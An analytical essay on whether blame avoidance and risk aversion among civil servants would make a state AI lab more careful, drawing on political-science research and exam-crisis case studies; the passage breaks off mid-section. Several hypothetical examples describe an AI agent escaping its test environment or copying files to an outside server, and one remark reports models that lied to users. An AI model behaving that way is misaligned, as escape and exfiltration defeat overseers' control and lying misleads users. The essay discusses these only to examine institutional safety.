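# Would officials' fear of blame make a government AI lab safer?

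## What is the disagreement about caution in a state AI lab?

A state AI lab is a government-owned or government-directed organisation that trains the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments already buy, regulate and test AI, but a state AI lab would build it. Proposals for such a lab come up mostly in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, because many people who expect AGI soon do not want a private company to control it.

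Some supporters also argue that civil servants would move more carefully than a startup because they fear visible failure. Sceptics agree that officials are afraid but doubt that the fear does any good. They argue that frightened officials write memos, hide problems and keep quiet about near misses. Both arguments are about blame, which people attract when others hold them responsible for a harm and believe they could have avoided it. Blame avoidance is anything someone does to escape or limit blame, before or after things go wrong.

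A state AI lab is still hypothetical in the United States. Private companies build the leading American systems, and the news of late 2026 gives little sign of a change. On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on their own industry, which was still not subject to any new law, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The government's new AI bodies have jobs other than building models. In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) describes it as a task force that will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. When the Justice Department set up its own task force in November, the attorney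 general said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported. In December, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it was possible that China, by stealing models, had fuller access to American frontier systems than Washington did.

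### What a state AI lab could look like

The form matters here, because fear of blame depends on who employs the researchers and who answers for their mistakes.

The simplest form of state AI lab is a federal agency that hires researchers as civil servants, much as NASA hires engineers. Another is a national laboratory like Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb. The Department of Energy owns Los Alamos and pays a contractor to run it. Researchers at a similar AI lab would work for the contractor, so arguments about how civil servants behave would apply directly only to the officials supervising them. An intelligence agency could also run the lab as a classified programme, and few outsiders would then know enough to blame anyone.

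The government could also direct companies that stay nominally private. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects roughly this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. He imagines a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government, in which the companies agree more or less voluntarily to merge. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

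A state lab need not be the only lab, though people often argue as if it were. Davidson and Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines "centralising", meaning either merging all Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. It treats outright nationalisation as one end of a spectrum. In one of its milder designs, the central project does only safety testing and pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data), and private companies adapt and sell the resulting models.

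Looser kinds of public control are already being discussed, and some writers call them nationalisation too. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes, and mentions reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares. Kalash would keep any such stake passive, with votes capped or suspended. A passive shareholder does not decide whether a training run goes ahead, so this is not a state AI lab in the sense used here, and officials' fear of blame would have no decision to influence. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes two proposals that are closer to a state lab. One is public management of computing and power on the model of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that took over hydroelectric development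 in the American South. The other is a "golden share", which gives a government a veto when public safety is at risk, so officials can be blamed for not using it.

### Who wants one and who does not

Aschenbrenner presents his essay more as a forecast than a recommendation. He predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, but he also argues for one. In his view, a private chief executive should not command what he expects to be the most powerful military weapon in existence, no company can protect its models from Chinese espionage without help from the intelligence agencies, and competing startups may neglect safety in a race. He wants the government's authority, and none of his arguments relies on officials being careful. He says he is not confident a government project would be competent, and he expects the critical period to be more like fighting a war than spending years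 on careful evaluations and safety standards.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in the same direction. Its November 2024 annual report recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. This official proposal for a state lab was meant to speed up development, which is a reason to doubt that such a lab would be slow.

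More recent support comes from people who distrust the companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that a "weapon of mass destruction" cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) criticizes a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, he says, regulators would block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies.

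Adam Thierer, an analyst at a free-market think tank, rejects all of this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He treats full ownership and partial stakes alike because both assume that AI is too important for competitive markets. Under either, he argues, officials would choose which firms and technical solutions to support, and the industry would stagnate. He would deal with the risks through general taxes and regulations. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* disputes Aschenbrenner's forecast. It argues that if AGI is one ingredient in thousands of products rather than a single all-purpose weapon, a government can protect its military secrets without controlling the whole industry. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively oppose a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress their uncertainty.

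### Would a government project be slower, and would that help?

The starkest claim about slowness is a one-sentence comment on the version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* posted to LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The commenter thought the post had missed the most important consideration, that centralisation "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress". Another participant in the thread credits the point to John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. The comment is only a prediction, though people sometimes cite it as an argument for a state project. Davidson supposed in a reply that Wentworth saw the delay as a benefit because it would leave more time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

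Participants in the thread used two historical comparisons to discuss whether the prediction is right. One asked whether central control had slowed the American nuclear programme, and was told that it had not, because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so the project could only speed things up. Fusion power was suggested as a better parallel. On this account, many groups pursued fusion in the 1960s, then most of the money went to one design, the tokamak (a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber), and progress slowed drastically. Another commenter objected that the missing ingredients were better magnets, materials and electronics, in which case fusion became centralised because it was hard, rather than becoming hard because it was centralised. That objection seems at least as plausible as the original account. Even if the original account is correct, fusion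 slowed because the money went to the wrong machine, not because anyone was being careful.

Davidson replied that he does not favour bureaucracy that slows everything and lowers competence "in a non-targeted way". He expects that good judgement about which risks to work on will be needed around the time of AGI, and an organisation that is bad at building AI may well be bad at choosing risks too. He still called the opposing position reasonable. Both sides could be right about different kinds of delay, since a month safety researchers spend studying a worrying result is worth much more than a month they spend waiting for a purchase order.

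A stronger argument for expecting caution from a state lab is that it could stop more easily. A company that discovers something alarming in its model can halt its work, but its rivals carry on. A single national project would have no domestic rival, and its leaders would have direct access to the president and the Pentagon, which would make it easier to pause, investigate and seek agreements with other countries. Supporters also expect national-security staff to be less willing than people in San Francisco to move fast and break things.

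The companies' statements support the part of this argument about rivals. Ya Libnan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases, arguing that only a law binds everybody. But he is asking for a regulator. If the government can order private laboratories to stop, it doesn't need to own one for that purpose, and the case for a state lab has to rest on something else, such as better information or more careful staff.

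Critics think a national project would be harder to stop. Forethought argues that if the government centralises AI development to beat China, that justification will make it politically difficult to pause at the crucial moment. Others predict that large subsidies would create institutional momentum to keep advancing the technology after it became dangerous, and that public opposition would drive the dangerous work into secrecy. They also doubt that one can generalise about national-security officials, who include the careful managers of nuclear deterrence but also the officials behind the Iran-Contra affair, who secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

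*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the leaders of any AGI project, public or private, will hide their progress for longer than they should, because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. The Manhattan Project's leaders likewise worked hard to hide it from Congress. Companies would have the same motives, so this is no argument for preferring them. But a government has classification powers that companies lack, so it would be able to hide more.

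Part of the case for a single project applies whether cautious officials or reckless founders run it. A commenter under Davidson and Hadshar's post compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic, so fewer projects mean fewer draws. Suppose each project independently carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. Five projects together then carry a risk of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Davidson disputed the analogy because one responsible laboratory could make every other draw safer by finding and sharing a reliable method of alignment. He later granted that companies had released models that plainly lied to users, but he did not expect an ordinary government-led project to do much better. He thought a well-designed one under responsible people could be far better.

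### Slowness, risk aversion, blame avoidance and safety

Much of this argument confuses four different things. One is slowness, which is only the time that work takes. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, the government set up a uranium committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. According to Situational Awareness, his colleague Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year. They were slow because most of them did not yet believe in the bomb, not because they worried that it might be dangerous.

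Risk aversion is a preference for a more certain option over a riskier one whose expected value is equal or higher. Suppose a research manager must choose between two training methods. One is sure to raise a model's test score by 50 points, while the other has an equal chance of raising it by 120 points or not at all, for an average gain of 60. A risk-averse manager chooses the certain 50, even if nobody would ever find out about the choice. Whether this makes the public safer depends on which loss the manager fears. A risk-averse manager who mainly fears losing a race to China could still cut a safety test short.

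Avoiding blame depends on what other people can see. A programme director who is already satisfied that a model is ready might order another review only so that someone else also signs the approval. The review might still catch a fault. Avoiding blame and improving safety conflict more sharply after a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose an AI agent gets out of its closed test environment and an engineer cuts the connection before it reaches anything. If the engineer reports the escape, other teams can fix the same security flaw, but everyone will also learn who left it there.

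Safety depends on how likely serious harm to the public is and how bad it would be. Aschenbrenner describes a case in which the other three give no clear guidance. Measurements of whether a model is under control look ambiguous, and the project's leaders must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Meanwhile, intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. The delay would make the project safer if it were spent on experiments that cleared up the ambiguity, but spending it on collecting approvals would leave the measurements unchanged. The official who decides can expect blame for an accident if she goes ahead or for a lost lead if she waits, so her fear favours delay only if she expects the accident to have worse consequences for her.

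## How do officials avoid blame?

Political scientists who study fear of blame usually start from the claim that voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Weaver (1986) made this claim in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, arguing that a politician who takes away a benefit loses more support than she would win by granting a similar one. Politicians therefore care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones. According to Weaver, they keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to somebody else or join whichever side is winning. They also give up control over decisions, even when keeping it would let them take credit for something popular.

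If the head of a state AI lab thinks this way, she has a reason to be careful, because a stolen model will hurt her more than a scientific breakthrough will help her. But the evidence that voters punish losses so heavily is mixed. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, cites findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare, one of the fields where researchers have relied most on Weaver's idea. This may matter less than it seems, because Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, point out that officials respond to the threat they perceive. A lab director may therefore fear punishment even if voters would not punish her.

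Weaver wrote about elected politicians, and AI researchers aren't elected. But the politicians who oversee a government lab may judge its researchers as harshly as they expect to be judged by voters. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan on elected officials who saw performance data. The data made the officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when it showed poor results.

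The British scholar Christopher Hood supplied much of the field's vocabulary in articles from the early 2000s and his 2011 book *The Blame Game*. In Hood's account, people blame an official only when they perceive an avoidable harm and see her as responsible for it, so she can escape blame by changing either perception. She can do that by preventing the harm, but she can also hide it, play it down or make someone else look responsible, which leaves the public in as much danger as before.

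Hood sorts the methods into three types. Presentational strategies change how people see an event, agency strategies change who is formally responsible for it, and policy strategies change what the organisation does or how it makes decisions.

### Changing how people see the event

An official who relies on presentation can deny that anything serious went wrong, make an excuse, change the subject or keep quiet. British ministers tried denial, excuses and silence after school examinations went wrong in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) followed both cases day by day. Estelle Morris, the education minister for England, at first denied responsibility and refused an independent inquiry. After she sacked the head of the exam regulator, he made damaging claims about her department's involvement, and she attacked him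 in return. Scottish ministers at one point admitted the problem but said their responsibility was limited. When a report on the failure came out, they left the exam authority to respond.

Suppose an AI agent in a state lab copies files to an outside server during a test. The director tells Congress that someone had configured the test environment wrongly. That may be true, but it suggests that nobody needs to study why the agent copied the files. Other labs with the same weakness learn nothing, so safety suffers. A state lab could also keep quiet more easily than an exam authority can. Scottish pupils and parents could see that results were missing, but few outsiders would notice files missing from a classified project.

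Concern about presentation can be useful, because a director who expects to defend herself in public may run tests that she would want to cite later. This helps less if she avoids tests that might embarrass her.

### Making someone else responsible

Delegation is the simplest agency strategy. Hinterleitner and Sager note that officials who decide whether to release potentially dangerous prisoners early often rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions. The official still bears political responsibility, but if a released prisoner kills someone, she can point to the experts' advice. Governments can likewise leave unpopular decisions to central banks and independent regulators.

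The British government delegated a harder job in 1993, when it launched the Child Support Agency to collect money from absent parents. The agency used a formula that was far too complex. Its backlog of cases grew, and many parents went without money they were owed. Labour ministers, who took office in 1997, repeatedly promised reforms. They blamed the previous government, the company that supplied the computer system and the agency itself. In 2008 they replaced the agency with a new commission, using reorganisation as another way to deflect blame.

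Partnerships with private companies can spread responsibility even further. Britain hired private consortia to renovate the London Underground, partly because they were supposed to take over the financial risk. One of the companies, Metronet, went bankrupt in 2007. Critics had pointed out from the start that the public still carried much of the risk, because the government had given the consortia large loan guarantees. Similarly, a contract between a state AI lab and its contractor could assign liability for a stolen model, but it would not protect the people the thieves used the model to attack.

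A state lab could also copy the parole system and ask an outside board to approve each new model. This would raise safety if the board could examine the model itself and stop its release, since its members would not share the director's deadlines. But if the director chose the members and they saw only her summary, the board could make the lab less safe. She might approve a model she would have held back if she were deciding alone, because several respected scientists would now share the blame.

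### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Policy strategies come closest to the caution people expect of civil servants. An official using one follows a fixed procedure, decides as part of a group, leaves individuals to bear the risk, or gives up the activity.

Automatic indexation is a standard example of a fixed procedure. In 1972 the US Congress linked Social Security pensions to prices, so that payments would rise without a new vote. This was the surrender of discretion that Weaver described, and it meant that members no longer had to defend the size of each increase but also lost the chance to take credit for it.

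In a state lab, the equivalent might be a rule against releasing any model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking ability. The rule would help if a president wanted the model released before a summit, because the director could say that she had no choice. It would do harm if the model passed the test but behaved strangely in a way the people who wrote the rule had not imagined, because an official who followed the rule would be easier to defend than one who delayed the project on a hunch. Research on defensive decisions, discussed later, gives some evidence of how often people choose the option that protects them.

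Group decisions have similar advantages and drawbacks. Hinterleitner and Sager describe officials who spread responsibility over as many policymakers as possible, which leaves less blame for each. A group may catch a mistake that one person would miss, but each member may also skip the technical appendix, assuming that the others have read it.

Shifting risk to individuals is less likely to help. A state lab could require every hospital or army unit that used its model to certify that the model was safe for the purpose. After an accident, the lab could use the signed certificate to blame the hospital, even though the lab knows far more about the model's faults. Certification would be useful only if the lab handed over its test results and the hospital had someone who could understand them.

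Whether abandoning an activity improves safety depends on the activity. If the lab stops giving its agents access to the internet, it removes a danger. But some safety research sounds alarming. For example, researchers may train a model to deceive them to learn how to detect deception. A director who worries about headlines will cancel that experiment before she cancels an ordinary training run, although the ordinary run may be more dangerous.

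Hinterleitner and Sager also describe as defensible policies whose benefits come early and whose drawbacks come late or are spread over many people. This should worry anyone who relies on blame to keep a state lab careful. If officials release a model that makes fraud a little easier everywhere, they may never face an identifiable victim. If a risk takes ten years to cause harm, their successors will probably have to deal with it.

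### Before and after the harm

Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which comes before an event has attracted blame, from reactive blame avoidance, which comes afterwards. In their model, an event may pass unnoticed or become what they call blameworthy. An official acting in advance tries to reduce the chance that an event becomes blameworthy, mostly through policy strategies. She also uses agency strategies to prepare for the dispute that will follow if she fails. Once the event has attracted blame, it is usually too late to delegate the decision or adopt a new procedure, so she has to rely mainly on presentation.

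Anticipatory blame avoidance matters more for safety because it affects decisions made while people can still prevent the harm. It influences who may stop a training run, what tests the lab performs and whether anyone writes down the results. Reactive blame avoidance usually comes after the harm has happened, but it can still affect the next accident because employees notice who lost their jobs after the last one.

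Officials can lower their chance of blame in advance without lowering the chance of harm. If a lab has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing a model to thieves, and the public would hear about 80 per cent of thefts, the director's yearly risk of public blame is 8 per cent. Better security that halved the chance of theft would reduce that risk to 4 per cent. Classifying every security report, so that the public heard about only 20 per cent of thefts, would reduce it to 2 per cent. Classification would be much cheaper than better security, but the chance of theft would still be 10 per cent.

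Government officials sometimes keep a subject out of view. Hinterleitner and Sager cite research on Switzerland, where economic integration with the European Union is a sensitive subject. To keep it from becoming a political fight, Swiss officials increasingly reach international agreements behind closed doors and adapt national laws only indirectly.

An official who hides or delegates a decision cannot easily take credit if it turns out well. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect officials to use these methods most where crises are common and credit is scarce. A state AI lab might bring plenty of both blame and credit. Its director could want credit for a breakthrough but have an advisory board take responsibility for the decision to release it.

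Pressure also varies between agencies. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, found that only three of the six British risk regulation systems they studied faced substantial demands for more openness. A secret lab might face hardly any. Its officials would then have less to fear from the public and more from the few people cleared to know about their work.

Nobody knows how common anticipatory blame avoidance is, because when it works, no scandal follows for researchers to study. A director may set up an advisory board for cover or for advice, and the board can look the same on paper either way. Leong and Howlett (2017), in *On credit and blame*, complain that analysts often cite blame and credit as motives without understanding them well. Hinterleitner and Sager suggest comparing policy areas with different levels of blame risk, or tracing an institution back to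 the decisions that created it. Until someone does this on a large scale, Hood's strategies are more useful as a list of officials' options than as a measure of how officials usually behave.

### What happened when the exams failed

Reactive blame avoidance is easier to observe, and the exam study by Hood and colleagues is unusually systematic. In Scotland, a newly merged exam authority had to introduce a new qualification and a new computer system at once. In August 2000 it first announced that results were missing for 1,200 candidates, but the eventual count was 16,748 with missing or incomplete data, out of about 147,000. In England two years later, the heads of the exam boards were accused of moving grade boundaries too far. Examiners reviewed the grades of 91,525 candidates and gave 1,945 of them a higher overall grade. Both failures put university places at risk, and for weeks nobody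 knew how many pupils were affected.

Hood and colleagues expected officials to first deny that there was a problem, then admit the problem but deny responsibility, and admit both only when they could no longer defend the earlier positions. If officials went straight to a full admission, a motive other than avoiding blame would better explain their behaviour.

To test this, the researchers collected every story about the failures in six newspapers for each country over roughly 100 days, 431 stories for Scotland and 231 for England. They rated the stories on a five-level "blame thermometer". The lowest level meant that even a minister's usual opponents were quiet or friendly, and the highest meant that her own supporters had turned on her and people were calling for resignations. The researchers then classified each public response by ministers and exam bodies and compared the responses with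 the blame ratings.

Ministers followed the predicted order only loosely. In both countries they announced inquiries and promised remedies very early, when the predicted response was plain denial. But their full admissions did come late, 14 days into the press storm in Scotland and 18 days into it in England. The exam bodies fitted the prediction less well. The chief executive of the Scottish authority resigned two days after the results were due, and the authority mixed apologies with reassurance from the beginning. The English regulator never accepted responsibility.

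A two-week delay could be serious if a state lab had lost control of a model and other governments needed to know. But people may be working on a problem even while officials publicly deny it. The Scottish authority announced a check of its data within days, well before ministers stopped arguing about who was to blame.

The researchers also tested whether any of the responses worked. They measured each day's blame by combining the number of stories with their ratings. They then predicted each day's level from the day before and estimated how far blame departed from that prediction after a minister acted. None of the 11 ministerial responses they tested in Scotland made a detectable difference, but 7 of the 12 in England did.

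| Days after results | What the English minister did | Estimated effect on the next day's blame |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Denied responsibility and refused an independent inquiry | +29 |
| 36 | Refused to reissue grades, denied interfering, ordered some re-marking | +34 |
| 37 | Promised a remedy and launched an independent inquiry | −38 |
| 39 | Denied interfering and blamed the regulator | −44 |
| 40 | Denied involvement and offered to release minutes | −9 |
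| 46 | Attacked the sacked regulator's complaints | −28 |
| 63 | Repeated the promise of a remedy, with help for universities | −16 |

Hood and colleagues lean toward the view that denial makes things worse and fixing the problem makes them better, since four of the five moves that preceded a fall included an apology or a practical remedy.

But the re-marking that the minister ordered on day 36 was also a practical remedy, and blame rose after it. The largest drop in blame came after she denied interfering and blamed the regulator. The first five moves in the table also happened within six days, with blame rising after two of them and then dropping after three. A news story might peak and fade in the same way whatever a minister did.

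The results are more useful as evidence against some common beliefs about blame. Announcing an inquiry had little immediate effect on the press, although politicians are supposed to be able to quieten a scandal this way. Neither inquiry, however, was a fully independent judicial one. Morris's resignation on day 71 made no detectable difference to the next day's coverage. Delegation did not reliably protect ministers either. England's minister resigned despite having both exam boards and a separate regulator to blame. Scotland's education minister had only one authority to blame and stayed in the government, although he moved to another post. With only two cases, the ministers' personalities could explain the difference, but the comparison gives a lab director some reason to doubt that an elaborate structure of boards and contractors would protect her.

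### Why the country matters

Hinterleitner and Sager expect blame to work differently across political systems. In the United States, Germany and Switzerland, power is divided among more levels of government than in the United Kingdom, so more people are involved in a failure and those at the top can escape blame more easily. Party discipline is weaker in the United States than in the other three countries, so American politicians have more reason to break ranks and blame an individual, while colleagues elsewhere tend to defend an official in trouble. Aggressive, personal press coverage can also make a loss look larger than it is. These predictions come from theory, and the article does not test them.

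Even within one country, whether a minister survives a failure depends heavily on the details. No British minister lost a job over the Child Support Agency, although its failure lasted much longer than the exam crisis that ended Morris's time as education minister. British ministers usually resign only over personal wrongdoing, and the agency ran its own operations, so opponents concentrated on its managers. Four politicians held the responsible cabinet post in 2005 alone, and each newcomer could ask for time to study the problem. Morris had intervened in the exam crisis herself and faced claims about her department's part in it, which made it harder for her to distance herself from it.

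Officials at an American state lab would probably have many others to blame, including contractors, congressional committees and other agencies. They would have fewer if the White House ran the project directly. Supporters of a single national project like the direct access it would have to the president. That access would also make the president easier to blame for an accident, which could encourage caution, but also easier to blame for a pause.

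### When blame avoidance does some good

Hood thought that officials could sometimes protect themselves without harming the public. According to Boerbaitz's review of *The Blame Game*, Hood argued that public accusations and counter-accusations can teach people how a government programme works. He also thought that a reorganisation could both shield a director from blame and improve her agency, so her motive need not determine whether the change was good. Boerbaitz objects that motives are hard to establish, which makes the theory hard to apply to particular cases. This is a bigger problem for explaining why a safety board exists than for judging whether it catches mistakes.

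Fear of blame can also lead officials to settle who is responsible for what. For example, the head of security at a state lab might refuse to approve a new building until she has a written agreement on whether she or the contractor controls access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. She may only want to protect her career, but until she asked, each side may have assumed that the other was checking who had access.

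A junior official who expects to become the scapegoat benefits from an agreement that clearly divides duties. Her superiors may prefer to leave it vague so that they can choose the scapegoat later. Whether fear of blame makes responsibilities clearer therefore depends partly on which of them writes the agreement.

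## Are public employees more risk-averse than private employees?

Fear of blame depends on an audience, but a state AI lab staffed by risk-averse people might be careful even with work that no outsider would ever hear about. Lee (2022), in *Risk aversion in the public sector workforce*, notes that people have long stereotyped public employees as "pathologically" risk-averse.

Researchers have used lottery tickets, family savings, hypothetical investments and a hypothetical epidemic to test the stereotype that public employees are more risk-averse. Public employees are usually somewhat more cautious than private ones when the choice is about money. In experiments where experienced managers made decisions about contracts, software or other people's lives, the difference disappeared or reversed.

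### A lottery ticket or a gift certificate

In 2000, the Dutch research organisation TNO surveyed people about their work and offered each respondent a choice between a gift certificate, a national lottery ticket and a donation to charity, each worth 25 guilders (about €11). *Public Sector Employees* (Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues, 2012) compares the choices of 2,662 employees. Of the private employees, 48 per cent chose the lottery ticket, compared with 35 per cent of the public employees.

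About half of this gap came from differences between the two workforces. Women made up 42 per cent of the public employees and 18 per cent of the private ones, and they chose the ticket less often than otherwise similar men. Public employees were also better educated, and better-educated people chose it less often too. After adjusting for these and other differences, such as age and income, Buurman and colleagues estimated that working in the public sector lowered the chance of choosing the ticket by 6.6 percentage points. The corresponding gap between women and men was 11.6 points.

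The advantage of this test is that people received what they chose. Earlier researchers had mostly asked employees how much they valued job security or what they would pay for a hypothetical lottery, and people may answer such questions the way they think a civil servant or businessman should.

But a lottery ticket is an odd measure of risk aversion. National lotteries normally pay out less than they take in, so the ticket was probably worth less on average than the certificate. Someone indifferent to risk would therefore have taken the certificate. The test shows who likes to gamble at poor odds, and a third of the public employees chose the ticket. The stakes were also small, at about 15 per cent of a household's daily disposable income.

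Few of these public employees did work that resembled running an AI lab. Buurman and colleagues counted schools, hospitals, nursing homes and welfare organisations as public, along with central and local government. But caution varies within the public sector. In *Risk Aversion and the Teaching Profession*, Ayaita and Stürmer (2019) used German survey data on 18,381 people and found that teachers were more risk-averse than even other civil servants, especially about their careers. A comparison that includes many teachers may therefore overstate how cautious government scientists are.

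One problem that Buurman and colleagues raise would make the true gap larger than it looks. They could only measure whether people wanted a little more risk than they already had. A salesman who works on commission may already have enough uncertainty and choose the certificate, even though he accepts far more risk in his life than a tenured teacher does.

### Where people keep their savings

Chang's *Risk aversion and public sector employment* looked at much larger stakes. It followed 6,276 South Korean employees from 2000 to 2017 and recorded the share of their total assets held in property, which Chang treated as the safer investment, and in financial assets such as stocks and bonds. People who started their careers in the public sector held about 68 per cent of their assets in property, compared with about 63 per cent for those who started in the private sector.

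Chang called property safer because an index of Korean property prices moved much less from month to month than the stock market did. But an index averages the prices of many homes, while a family usually owns just one, and its price can fall even when the average doesn't. Chang also counted bank deposits as financial assets, the riskier category, so an employee who rented a flat and kept everything in a savings account would have counted as a risk-taker. Chang reduced this problem by also looking at stocks, and public employees were less likely to hold those too.

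Other things could also explain a gap of five percentage points. In about 30 per cent of the yearly records, people owned no property, so the result depends heavily on who managed to buy a home. A steady government salary may make it easier to get a mortgage. Chang also could not account for help from parents, which may matter more than attitude to risk when young people buy flats in Seoul.

### Does a public setting make people cautious?

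A civil servant may turn down a gamble because she is cautious by nature or because she thinks her job requires caution. Weißmüller (2021), in *Publicness and micro-level risk behaviour*, tried to separate these explanations in an online experiment with 400 Germans. She asked a randomly chosen half to imagine managing investments for a public institution, and the rest to imagine doing so for a private firm. Each participant made 57 choices. Thirty were between a certain sum and a chance of a larger one, in millions of euros. The other 27 were between a smaller sum now and a larger one later.

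From the gambles, Weißmüller calculated how heavily each person marked down a reward for being uncertain. She used the formula

V = A / (1 + hθ)

where A is the size of the reward, θ is the odds against winning it, and V is what the gamble is worth to that person. Suppose the gamble is a 25 per cent chance of €80 million. The odds against winning are three to one, so θ is 3. Someone who is indifferent to risk has an h of 1 and values the gamble at €20 million, which is its average payout. Someone with an h of 2 values it at only about €11.4 million. The higher a person's h, the more risk-averse she is.

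The imaginary employer made no detectable difference to h, but the 82 people in the sample who really worked in the public sector marked down risky rewards about 1.5 times as steeply as the private employees. Weißmüller had adjusted for age, sex, impulsiveness and what people said about their own attitude to risk. In her illustration, the average public employee would accept a certain €25 or so in place of an even chance of winning €100, while the average private employee would want about €35. The gamble pays €50 on average, so the private employees were quite cautious too.

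In Weißmüller's study, reminding people that they worked for the government was not enough to make them careful. This is evidence against the idea that a state lab could hire anyone and rely on the setting to make them cautious. The evidence is weak because reading a paragraph on a screen is a poor substitute for working in a real government job, with oversight from an inspector general and congressional hearings.

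Her comparison of real employees also has limits. The 82 civil servants were all German, had jobs for life and had never worked in the private sector, so American federal employees may differ from them. Participants chose only between possible gains, never losses, and the money was imaginary. Weißmüller cites experiments in which people treated real and hypothetical rewards much alike, while Buurman and colleagues cite evidence that people take more risks when the money isn't real. Even if they do, the gap between public and private employees could remain, as long as imaginary money increased risk-taking equally in both groups.

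The public employees were also more patient with small rewards. Offered €100 in 100 days, the average public employee would have settled for about €79 immediately and the average private employee for about €62. With medium and large rewards, the groups did not differ significantly. Patience might be useful to someone deciding whether to hold back a model, but waiting for a hypothetical payment is easier than holding back a model while a rival catches up.

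### Managers who were no more cautious

Chang cites experiments in which public managers were not consistently more risk-averse than private ones, and under some conditions were less so. The experimenters recruited 150 public and 150 private managers in the United States. Most were senior, and the typical participant managed 100 to 249 employees.

One task was a well-known puzzle about a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. Some of the managers chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The others chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people would certainly die or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so the puzzle tests risk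 aversion more cleanly than a lottery ticket does.

When the experimenters described the outcomes as lives saved, 24 per cent of public managers and 28 per cent of private managers gambled, which was not a significant difference. When they described the outcomes as deaths, 77 per cent of public managers and 64 per cent of private managers gambled. That difference passed only a lenient statistical test, so it is weak evidence that public managers are more willing to gamble. The experiment provides stronger evidence that wording can affect managers' choices far more than whether they work in the public or private sector.

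The experimenters also tested whether managers stick with what they already have. In one task, managers chose among contractors who offered different savings, and some of them first read how much their unit had tried to save on such contracts in the past. Private managers tended to choose the familiar figure, while public managers did so less consistently. In another task, on replacing old software, public managers showed no significant preference for the package they already used. But each task split 300 managers among eight groups, so the groups averaged fewer than 40 people and the experiment could easily have missed a real preference.

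These managers decided alone, whereas a lab's managers would take cues from their colleagues and bosses. In *Risk culture in public and private organizations*, Bozeman and Kingsley (1998) surveyed managers on whether their colleagues and bosses took risks and encouraged others to. The answers differed a great deal between organisations, but whether an organisation was public or private explained little of the variation. Managers reported less risk-taking where there was more red tape, where promotion depended little on performance and where elected officials were heavily involved. They reported more where top managers trusted their employees and where the organisation's mission was clear.

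A state AI lab could easily have some features that discourage risk-taking and others that encourage it. If it answered to the White House, elected officials would be heavily involved, which should make it more cautious. But "reach AGI before China" is a very clear mission, and a director who had recruited famous researchers would probably trust them. Both the clear mission and the trust should encourage risk-taking. Bozeman and Kingsley's findings are therefore more useful for comparing lab designs than for predicting that a public lab would be careful.

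### Do cautious people choose government, or does government make them cautious?

Public employees may be more cautious because cautious people prefer government work (selection) or because the work makes people cautious (socialisation). If socialisation is the cause, researchers who join a state lab from OpenAI or Anthropic should become more careful after a few years in the job. They will probably stay as they were if the cause is selection.

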